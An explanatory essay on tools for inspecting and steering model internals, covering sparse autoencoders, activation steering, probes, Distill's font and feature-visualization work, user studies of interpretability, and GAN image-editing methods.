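# Tools that let people inspect and adjust a model's internals

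## Activations, features and steering: the basic terms

People usually control a generative AI model by typing a request and rewording it if the reply isn't what they wanted. A smaller group of tools shows people some of the numbers the model computes on the way to its output and lets them change those numbers directly, often with a slider. Researchers have built such tools for fonts, images, music and text. Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide explains how a visitor to that public website can pick a concept inside an open language model, turn it up or down, and compare the ordinary and altered replies side by side.

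It is harder than it looks to judge whether inspecting and adjusting a model's internals works better than asking the model, partly because a tool can give people more control without more understanding, or the reverse. Following a single sentence through a language model introduces most of the terms needed to discuss this.

### From a prompt to the next word

Neuronpedia's guide uses the example prompt "The most iconic structure on Earth is". A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, the units a language model works with. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. If each word is one token, this prompt has seven. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the output of earlier layers and adds its own to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The list of numbers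 at one layer for one token is an *activation*. Its length depends on the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two small models whose activations hold 512 and 1,024 numbers.

Information moves only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later. The activation at the last token can draw on the whole text, so it is the one that matters for predicting the next word.

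After the last layer, the model turns that activation into one raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary held only "the", "a" and "probably", with logits of 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities of all the tokens together form the *next-token distribution*. The program running the model picks either the most likely token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities. Settings such as temperature control how random the draw is. The program then appends the token to the text and runs the model again.

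A person can control a model at run time by changing the prompt, the activations, or the next-token distribution. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts control methods this way, as does an earlier survey, *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024). These methods can leave the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. Fine-tuning, the main alternative, changes the weights through further training.

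A person can understand prompts and word probabilities by looking at them, but an activation is a list of 512 or more unlabelled numbers, and displaying the raw numbers would not help anyone understand it.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

In some layers, each number is the output of one *neuron*. A tool can sometimes label these numbers one at a time, with labels such as "dogs" or "French", but often this doesn't work because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older image classifier, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

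The usual explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts must share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) supported this explanation with experiments on tiny trained networks, and the phenomenon became known as superposition. It is possible because a list of 512 numbers has room for many more than 512 directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, though only 512 can be at exact right angles. The drawback is interference, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a reading of one concept picking up others that overlap with it. If two directions overlap by a tenth and the second concept is present at a value of 5, the first will read 0.5 even when it is absent. Interference stays small as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

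Superposition isn't the only reason a neuron can stand for unrelated things, though. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on/off neuron. Every text belongs to one of four equally common kinds, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for just one kind, the model can predict that kind's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of about 0.82. If it fires for two kinds, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so the neuron ends up standing for two unrelated kinds of text without any superposition.

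A *direction* is a better unit to look at than a single neuron. It is a list of numbers as long as the activation, which specifies a proportion of every neuron. A single neuron is the special case with one 1 and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a direction and an activation number by number and adding the results gives one figure for how far the activation points that way. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write an activation as a weighted sum of such directions, one per concept. This is the linear representation hypothesis, a working assumption with good support and known exceptions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) lists exceptions including concepts that small models encode nonlinearly and concepts that take up several dimensions.

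### Sparse autoencoders

A direction that an interpretability method finds, and that people then treat as one concept, is a *feature*. The commonest tool for finding features in bulk is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to take an activation apart and put it back together. The version that Bricken and colleagues trained amounts to two equations:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + D f

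Here x is the activation, in their main example a list of 512 numbers. The list b, also 512 long, is a learned baseline that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. E, the encoder, is a grid of 4,096 rows and 512 columns, and each row tests for one feature. The list c holds 4,096 learned offsets, which set how much evidence each feature needs. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result, f, is a list of 4,096 feature values, most of them zero. D, the decoder, has 4,096 columns of 512 numbers each, and every column is the direction of one feature. The last symbol, x̂, is the rebuilt activation. Written out, the second equation is a sum:

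x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

where d₁ is the first column of D and f₁ the first feature value. Since most values are zero, only a short list of terms remains for any one token, and a person can read a short list.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a constant times the sum of the feature values. A larger constant gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations. Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix as both encoder and decoder. Later SAEs often use a per-feature threshold instead of plain ReLU.

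Features found this way don't come with meanings, so someone, usually a language model, reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a *feature label*. One feature that Bricken and colleagues examined closely seems to stand for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those where its value is above 5. The neuron that tracks the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well, so the feature also affects the output. They reported choosing this feature because it was easy to check.

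Most features get far less scrutiny. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the training objective rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

### Steering: adding a direction

*Activation steering* means changing activations while the model runs, usually by adding a direction:

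h′ = h + a·v

h is the original activation, v the direction, a the *steering strength*, and h′ the activation that the model carries on with. The weights stay fixed. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes it, the remaining layers process the changed activation and produce the next-token distribution from it.

To see what the strength does, consider a toy example where h = (2, −1, 0.5) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), a direction of length 1.

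| Strength a | h′ | Reading along v | Length of h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1, 0.5) | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | (3.2, −1, 2.1) | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 10 | (8, −1, 8.5) | 11.6 | 11.7 |

The reading along v rises by exactly a. A negative strength pushes the activation the opposite way. At strength 2, the activation still keeps a good share of what was there before. At strength 10, nearly its whole length lies along v, and the −1 in the middle, which steering didn't change, is tiny compared with the other two numbers. Any information it carried will be hard for later layers to detect. This is one simple way in which *off-target effects* arise, which are changes in the output that the user didn't intend.

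There are several ways to get the direction v. An early method, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) credits to Turner and colleagues, recorded the activations for "Love" and for "Hate" and subtracted one from the other. Averaging the activations over many examples on each side before subtracting gives a steadier direction, called the mean difference. Using a column of an SAE's decoder as v is called *feature steering*. A variant, clamping, sets the feature to a fixed value instead of adding to it.

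In a typical set-up, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds a·v at layer 40 for every token, uses greedy decoding so that differences between outputs aren't due to chance, and runs the model again with a = 0 as a control.

The strength on a slider means little by itself, because activations are much larger in some models than in others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports an average activation spread of about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so it multiplies the strength, a, by the length of the activation.

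### Reading a property and changing it

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. To build one for the user's presumed age, for example, a researcher collects activations from conversations with younger and older users, then trains a direction w so that the product of w and h is high for one group and low for the other. A squashing function turns the product into a probability, which a dashboard can show.

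The probe's direction w often works badly for steering, even when it detects a concept reliably. Adding the direction for old age, for example, may not make the model treat the user as older. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma models. The probes detected their concepts with an average score of 0.940, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but their directions averaged only 0.098 out of 2 for steering. The mean difference detected concepts about as well (0.942) and scored more than twice as high for steering (0.239), though that is still poor.

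The best direction for detecting a feature isn't always the right one for steering. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first rises by 1 when a review is positive but also varies with the review's length, and the second varies only with length. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the effect of length, so its direction is (1, −1). The average difference between positive and negative reviews is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second number, which has nothing to do with sentiment.

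Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the same directions are best for probing and steering in three models, for truthfulness and sentiment. They built a continuous range of directions from a probe-like one to the mean difference, and compared them at equal side effects, measured by how much steering shifted the next-token distribution after neutral sentences. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The exact position of the best steering direction varied with the layer, the texts and the steering method.

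The mismatch between probing and steering shows up elsewhere too. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that, in a medical test, a probe's confidence on a given case had no relation to how much steering changed that case (a correlation of −0.002). The best layer can also differ. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that, in models that handle several kinds of input, steering worked best in an earlier window of layers than probing, before the model had committed to a token, though in one of the models steering peaked late. Wattenberg and Viégas had already named the general problem the predict/control discrepancy. In an interface, a gauge that reads a feature and a slider that adjusts it may therefore need different directions, and an accurate gauge is little evidence that the slider will work.

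### Control and understanding

*Control* means getting the output one wants. Measuring it takes at least two scores, because a reply of "coffee coffee coffee" mentions the topic but isn't coherent. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered models toward ten simple topics, including coffee and chess, on open-ended prompts, and measured how often the topic appeared and how coherent the text remained. Wu and colleagues have a language model grade each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. They combine the grades with a harmonic mean, so one low grade lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the result 0.

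*Understanding* a model means being able to predict or explain what it does. In the standard automated test, which Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model writes a label for a feature, then predicts from the label alone where the feature will activate in new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. A label about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no label. These scores need careful interpretation, because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values do nearly as well on several common evaluations as fully trained ones. The test also measures a language model's predictions, so finding out whether a tool helps its users understand a model requires asking them to predict what the model will do and checking their answers.

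An edit can reliably change a model's answer without locating the source of the original answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit did this by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Prompting is the fair comparison for claims of better control, because people already have it and it requires no access to the model's internals. It does have faults. For example, Wang and colleagues note that small changes in wording can shift a model's performance a good deal. Still, Bhalla and colleagues found that interventions on internals often damaged coherence and did worse than prompting, even on topics chosen to be easy.

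Jørgensen and Hansen object that the prompting baseline can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That seems right for a researcher who wants to know whether a feature means what its label claims, because doing worse than a prompt doesn't settle that question. But the objection is a weak defence of a slider meant for users, who can type "Write a poem about baseball" and get the full benefit of that training. A control on the model's internals has to work better than the prompt or show users something about the model that the prompt can't.

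## Distill's proposal for interpretability as an aid to human thinking, and the experiments that tested it

The hope that people could learn something by looking inside a model predates chatbots. In *Visualizing Representations*, Chris Olah (2015) presented his techniques for drawing high-dimensional data as a first step towards understanding how deep neural networks work internally. The blog post was subtitled "Deep Learning and Human Beings", and he listed user interfaces among its topics. Over the next few years, he and a small group of colleagues, several of them at Google, developed the idea in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal whose articles contained interactive diagrams.

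In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, published in Distill in December 2017, Carter and Nielsen argued that interfaces to a model's internal representations could change how people think as well as what they can make. They drew on Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal that computers should augment human intellect.

### The font tool

Carter and Nielsen's main example is a tool for varying the design of a font. A letter on a grid of 64 × 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe. James Wexler used more than 50,000 fonts from the open web to train a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, to draw the letter from only 40 numbers. Each setting of the 40 numbers, called a latent vector, gives one font, and all the possible settings make up the model's *latent space*. Most points in that space correspond to fonts that weren't in the training data.

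To find the direction for boldness, the tool averages the latent vectors of some bold fonts, averages those of some ordinary fonts, and subtracts:

b = mean(bold) − mean(not bold)

z′ = z + a·b

Here z is the latent vector of the font the user starts with, a is the slider's position, and z′ is the vector from which the network draws the new font. This is the mean difference again, applied to the generator's input instead of to an activation in the middle of a network. Suppose latent vectors held two numbers instead of 40, the bold fonts averaged (1.2, 0.4) and the ordinary ones (0.2, 0.6). The bolding vector would be (1, −0.2), and adding half of it to a font at (0.5, 0.3) would give (1, 0.2). (In Wexler's model all latent vectors have the same length, so the real tool uses a modified addition that preserves it.)

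Users can also make their own sliders from examples, without having to define the feature they want to control. To control serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters, a user drags five to ten serif fonts into one box and five to ten sans-serif fonts into another. The browser computes the difference and creates a serif slider.

The bolding slider does more than thicken strokes. A simple program that adds pixels around the edges of a capital A soon fills in the hole at the top. Type designers avoid this, and the network learned to avoid it from their fonts. As the user makes the A bolder, the crossbar moves down and the inner strokes thicken more slowly than the outer ones, so the hole stays open and the letter stays legible. The letters' height also stays roughly constant, as in professional bold fonts.

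Carter and Nielsen noted that many of the generated fonts lack the tail on the capital Q, and that high boldness has unintended effects, making the edges rough and the serifs start to disappear. They also doubted that one boldness vector could suit every font, since designers bold serif and sans-serif fonts differently, and they expected better methods to replace it within a few years. The same arithmetic works on generated faces, and researchers have built image and music editors around it, but the side effects in these uses can be worse. In some face models, adding a "smile" vector also made faces look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training photos.

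### Handing over a task or gaining a concept

Carter and Nielsen distinguish between two ways of using a computer. In *cognitive outsourcing*, a person gives the computer a problem, such as finding the best move in a game of Go, and receives an answer. In *cognitive transformation*, the person learns new operations and starts thinking with them. For example, an experienced Photoshop user can think "apply the clone stamp to that layer", which nobody could have thought before the software existed. Descartes's use of algebra to describe geometry and Feynman's diagrams of particle interactions are more significant examples.

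By this standard, typing "make this font bolder" is outsourcing. A serif slider could be transformation if its user starts to think of "how serifed" a font is as a quantity to adjust. Carter and Nielsen did not test whether this happened with users. They admitted that their criterion, whether a tool helps people think and create in new ways, is subjective and hard to measure, and suggested judging the approach in the long run by whether creators widely adopted such tools.

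Bret Victor, an interface designer, read a draft and disagreed with nearly all of it. In *Is this the civilization we really want?*, Victor (2017) asked whether the bolding slider gives the user the bolded font or the principle behind it. He thought a tool augments people's intelligence only if they come away understanding the subject better. He borrowed the computer scientist Alan Kay's comparison between a bicycle, which amplifies its rider's effort, and a car, which does the work and lets the driver's muscles wither. Victor thought the font tool was like a car, producing ugly fonts for people who didn't know any better, and that a good book or class would teach them more.

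Carter and Nielsen thanked Victor in the published essay but kept several of the sentences he had criticized, including one about ordinary people exploring "the space of meaningful fonts". But they conceded much of his main point, writing that the principle about enclosed space is "merely implicit in the model" and that a better tool would find such principles and show them to the user.

Victor seems right about the slider as it stood. Its users see the crossbar of the A move down but have to work out why on their own. They may still learn something, and an experiment could test this by asking them, after a session with the slider, to sketch the bold version of a letter they hadn't seen. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) describes a related test, in which people adjust a generative model's internal variables until its output matches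 a target. People who understand what each control does should match the target more easily.

### Pictures of what a neuron detects

The 40 latent numbers are the font model's input. Other *Distill* articles dealt with a network's middle layers, which are harder to show. This work grew out of Google's early attempts to visualize how networks process images, which Olah and Satyanarayan recall as "psychedelic" in the 2018 blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Google released the code as DeepDream, and artists began using it.

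In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and Schubert (2017) set out the refined technique. A researcher picks one neuron in an image classifier, starts from random noise, and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise that neuron's activation. The result is a synthetic image that activates the neuron very strongly. Without constraints, the image tends to look like noise, so researchers add them, for example by shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps so that only robust patterns survive.

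The argument for synthetic images, even though it would be easier to collect the photographs that activate the neuron most, is that photographs don't separate what causes the activation from what usually appears with it. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photos of dogs don't show whether a neuron responds to the eyes or to the whole face. An image made by raising the activation directly should contain only what causes it.

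The full *Building Blocks* article (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined these pictures with other techniques. It used GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier also known as Inception V1, which applies the same few hundred detectors, called *channels*, at every position in a picture. When a channel has a high value at some position, the article's interface shows the synthetic image for that channel, perhaps a floppy ear, instead of the channel's number. It also estimates how much the channel contributed to the model's answer by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the answer's score rises with that activation. If the floppy-ear channel has an activation of 3 and each extra unit adds 0.2 to the score for "Labrador retriever", its estimated contribution is 0.6. Hundreds of channels are too many to read, so the interface can merge those that tend to be active together into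 a handful of groups, which it must recompute for each input picture.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" favoured pictures over words as labels. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in droopiness, length and surroundings, and the label "floppy ear" would hide those differences. The paper also discussed whether people should trust these displays. Some neurons are polysemantic, and methods for estimating contributions were known to be unreliable, especially when tracing an answer back to the pixels. The paper argued that it can be useful to think of a neuron as a detector even if it is an imperfect one. It also held that an interface should not lead users to false conclusions about the model, which can only be checked by testing it with users.

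The last of the major tools was the Activation Atlas, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues presented in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). It shows combinations of neurons that are active together, rather than single neurons. They collected activations from a million photographs, arranged them on a plane with similar ones close together, averaged the activations within each cell of a grid, and made a synthetic image for each average. The result looks like a map of what the network can tell apart.

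The atlas let its makers predict a mistake the model would make. They saw noodles in the regions that separated woks from frying pans, which suggested that the model was using the food to identify the pan. They then pasted noodles into the corner of frying-pan pictures and fooled the model about 45% of the time. This is good evidence that the atlas can lead an expert to a true and surprising fact about a model, but it doesn't show how often the atlas misleads people or what someone other than its makers would learn from it.

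### Do the pictures help people predict a neuron?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues turned the question into a task with right and wrong answers. A participant studied reference images for one GoogLeNet channel, nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then saw two new photographs and had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

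Participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. In the second experiment, participants again did better with photographs when they saw a single reference image. Experts did no better than lay people. It made little difference whether the researchers chose the channels at random or picked ones known for their clear pictures, which is evidence against the suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative.

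The test may have favoured photographs, because the two new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied to this objection that people want explanations of how models behave on natural images. That's reasonable, but it doesn't address the claim that synthetic images isolate causes better.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a different part covered by a square in the average colour of the pixels it hid. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. The main experiment had five groups of 50 online workers, and each group saw a different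 kind of reference image.

Participants who saw synthetic images answered correctly 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the crucial patch scored between 66% and 67%, and those who saw no reference images scored 60%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants. Two rules of thumb that ignore the channel, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, scored 63%.

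The pictures raised scores by about seven points compared with no pictures, and synthetic ones had no special advantage. Showing both kinds side by side, as researchers usually do, brought no further improvement. The test's main weakness is that its squares were 90 pixels across, which limited how precisely they could hide an eye and leave the face visible. A finer test might favour synthetic images more.

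Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, then asked whether better models are easier to interpret. They repeated the forced-choice test on nine image models and 767 units, with more than 1,900 online workers and 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for every model. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, even though the largest had 13 times as many parameters. Participants were more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images for every model.

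They also made the task slightly harder for two of the models. Until then, the new photographs had been the most and least activating ones in the whole collection. When the researchers drew them from the 99th percentile instead, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it fell close to guessing. People had learned to recognize the images that activated a unit most strongly but knew much less about how it responded to ordinary inputs, which is what matters for a tool that shows features on those inputs.

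Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the synthetic images can misrepresent what a unit does. They added small circuits to a network so that a unit's synthetic image showed an arbitrary picture while the network processed photographs as before. This works because synthetic images look so unlike photographs that a circuit can detect them and feed the unit a different input. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such circuits, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that unmodified networks process synthetic images very differently from natural ones. A unit's response to synthetic images is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how the unit responds to natural images.

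### When the whole model is on display

An image classifier is a hard case, and perhaps people do better when the model is simple enough to show in full. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 online participants. The task was to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. In its simplest form the model is one line:

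price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet + a constant

Some participants saw these weights, while others saw only the model's inputs and prediction. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts about the apartment or eight. They made sure every version gave the same predictions on almost all the apartments in the test, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the display.

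In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions, so in a narrow sense they understood it. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, even though following it would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than they were.

More worryingly, people who could see the model's weights corrected one of its mistakes less than people who couldn't. The model had priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, because its formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

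Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers drew attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. The fourth experiment tested the explanation by adding a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights again did worse at correcting the error when there was no message, but the difference essentially went away when the message was shown. The researchers suggested asking people for their own judgement first, flagging unusual cases, and hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them.

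This was close to the best case for transparency, because the display left nothing out, the arithmetic was easy, and most people know roughly what makes an apartment expensive. People have more trouble with more complicated models. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 participants worked through simple models by hand, and their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. But the apartment buyers weren't trying to change the model, and none of these experiments gave participants a slider. Someone who can turn a weight up and watch the price move may learn things that a static display doesn't teach.

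### From neurons to sparse features

*Distill*'s editors announced a one-year hiatus in July 2021, which they said might last indefinitely, and cited burnout among the volunteers who ran it. Its research programme had already shifted towards looking for meaningful algorithms in the weights between neurons, as in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Olah's later work on superposition offered a possible reason why single neurons had been such poor units to display. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) also left open the possibility that networks encode concepts in combinations of units, although their participants did better than chance, so people could interpret individual units to some extent.

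Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for those combinations. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies them to image models and requires that people be able to interpret an explanation, test it with controlled experiments, and use it to intervene precisely in what the model does. These criteria keep much of *Distill*'s ambition, including letting people change a model as well as inspect it, and public feature browsers such as Neuronpedia now offer something similar for language models. But the criteria concern understanding the model, whereas Carter and Nielsen wanted their designer to learn about fonts.

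Better units still need testing with people. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, first checked the forced-choice task. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, two models from the 2023 study. Participants could often choose correctly by working out what the unit didn't respond to. ResNet-50 had looked easier to interpret, at 83% against 80%, but correcting for these baselines reverses the ranking, because ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 was about 27 above.

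Colin and colleagues therefore dropped the forced choice. They trained sparse autoencoders on six image models and showed participants a feature's synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it, and heatmaps of where it was active. In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 responses. In the table, a click score of 50 is chance level, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

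| Model | Training | Click score | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled photos | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled photos | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | photos with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | unlabelled photos | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | photos with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | unlabelled photos | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

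The four lowest scores, all below that of ViT-B, an older model of the same size, went to general-purpose models that developers now use as the basis for many other systems. People did best with models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions of a picture. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, scored well above DINOv2. The study covered only six models, so these patterns could easily change. It also didn't compare sparse features with single neurons, so it can't show how much the autoencoders helped.

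Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model whose features they located least accurately and described least consistently. This should worry anyone who builds feature browsers, because users' reports that the features make sense to them are weak evidence that they understand the model.

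## Editing images and music through a generator's internal directions

Changing an internal number in a model that generates pictures changes the picture, whereas the models in those tests only recognize pictures and don't produce them. From about 2018, researchers used this to build editors in which a user could paint trees into a photograph or drag a face from young to old without typing anything.

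### From a latent code to a picture

Most of these editors relied on a generative adversarial network (GAN). Developers train a GAN's two networks against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. After training, the generator works alone. Its input is a latent code, usually written z, a list of numbers (often 512), each drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The generator's first layers turn the code into a coarse grid, and later layers enlarge the grid and add detail until it is a finished image. A small change to the code usually changes the picture slightly.

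A person can change the latent code, which affects the whole picture, or change activations partway through the network, where each part of the picture has its own set of numbers.

### Painting trees and doors

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for controls in the middle layers of generators that draw churches, bedrooms and other scenes. The fourth layer outputs 512 small maps of the picture, each of which they call a *unit*. To find out what a unit stands for, they generated many pictures, used a separate model to mark the pixels that showed a tree, a door or a sofa, and compared the marked area with the area where the unit was active. They scored the match as the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either. If a unit is active on 30 pixels, a table covers 40 and the two share 20, the score is 20/50, or 0.4. One unit in a dining-room generator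 scored 0.34 for tables that varied in colour, shape and clutter.

Online workers also described what activated each of the 512 units in a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half the descriptions used the same word, and the other 311 had no such shared description. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of the 201, and most raters accepted the label for 149 of those.

A unit could be active wherever there is a tree without helping to draw the tree. Bau and colleagues therefore set groups of units to zero, or to a fixed high value, and measured how much of the object disappeared or appeared. For each kind of object, an optimization procedure chose the 20 units with the largest effect. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off the 20 units for people, curtains or windows removed most of that object, but tables and chairs only shrank. Windows were much harder to remove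 from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The researchers guess that an object is harder to remove if the training photographs of that type of room rarely lack it, since conference rooms always have chairs and bedrooms nearly always have windows.

Switching on units added objects only in plausible places. The same 20 units produced a door on a church wall, in a size and style that suited the building, but nothing in the sky or on a tree. People who make these edits therefore also learn where the model will add an object.

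The most practical result was a way to repair flawed pictures. A person found 20 units responsible for visible flaws in about ten minutes by looking at the pictures that activated each unit most. Bau and colleagues switched these units off and tested pictures in which the units had been strongly active. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired pictures 72.4% of the time.

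Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, built GANPaint, which applies the technique to real photographs. The user uploads a photo, chooses to draw or erase, picks an object such as a tree or a dome, sets the brush size and strength, and paints. The editor then overwrites the units for that object in the painted area:

r′ = (1 − m) · r + m · s · p

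Here r is a unit's original value at one position, and m is 1 for the object's units inside the painted area and 0 everywhere else. The unit's average value for that kind of object is p, and s is the strength. Setting s to 0 erases the object. Edits are coarse because the maps have only 8 × 8 positions and the picture has 256 × 256 pixels, so each position covers 32 × 32 pixels.

Real photographs are hard to edit because the editor must first find a code that reproduces the photo, and the generator can only reproduce what it has learned to draw. A generator trained on churches, for example, leaves out the people and cars. GANPaint addresses this by training a small extra network after each edit, which adjusts the generator's later layers until the unpainted part of the image matches the original photo. This takes about 30 seconds, so users see a rougher preview first.

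In a test with 206 online workers, GANPaint's results looked more realistic than those of most standard methods for pasting the new object into the photo. One of these methods, Laplacian blending, came close, with 47.2% of the votes against GANPaint. The workers judged only realism, so the test doesn't show whether people using the editor got the picture they wanted. In one failure similar to the conference room example, a user tried to remove all the chairs from a scene, but distorted shapes like chair legs stayed behind.

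### An age slider that adds glasses

Adjusting units suits objects that occupy a place in the picture. For properties of a whole face, such as age, researchers looked for directions in the latent space. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) generated 500,000 faces and used a classifier to score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used 70% of them to train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their latent codes. Like the font tool's sliders, the slider for each attribute adds a multiple of a direction, n, to the latent code. Here n is the direction at right angles to the linear classifier's boundary.

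In an earlier paper on the method, *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), the boundaries correctly sorted at least 95% of the held-out extreme faces and between 75% and 90% of 480,000 ordinary ones. Random codes almost never lie more than 5 units from a boundary, which gives the slider a natural range. When an edit pushes a code well beyond that range, the face stops looking like the same person.

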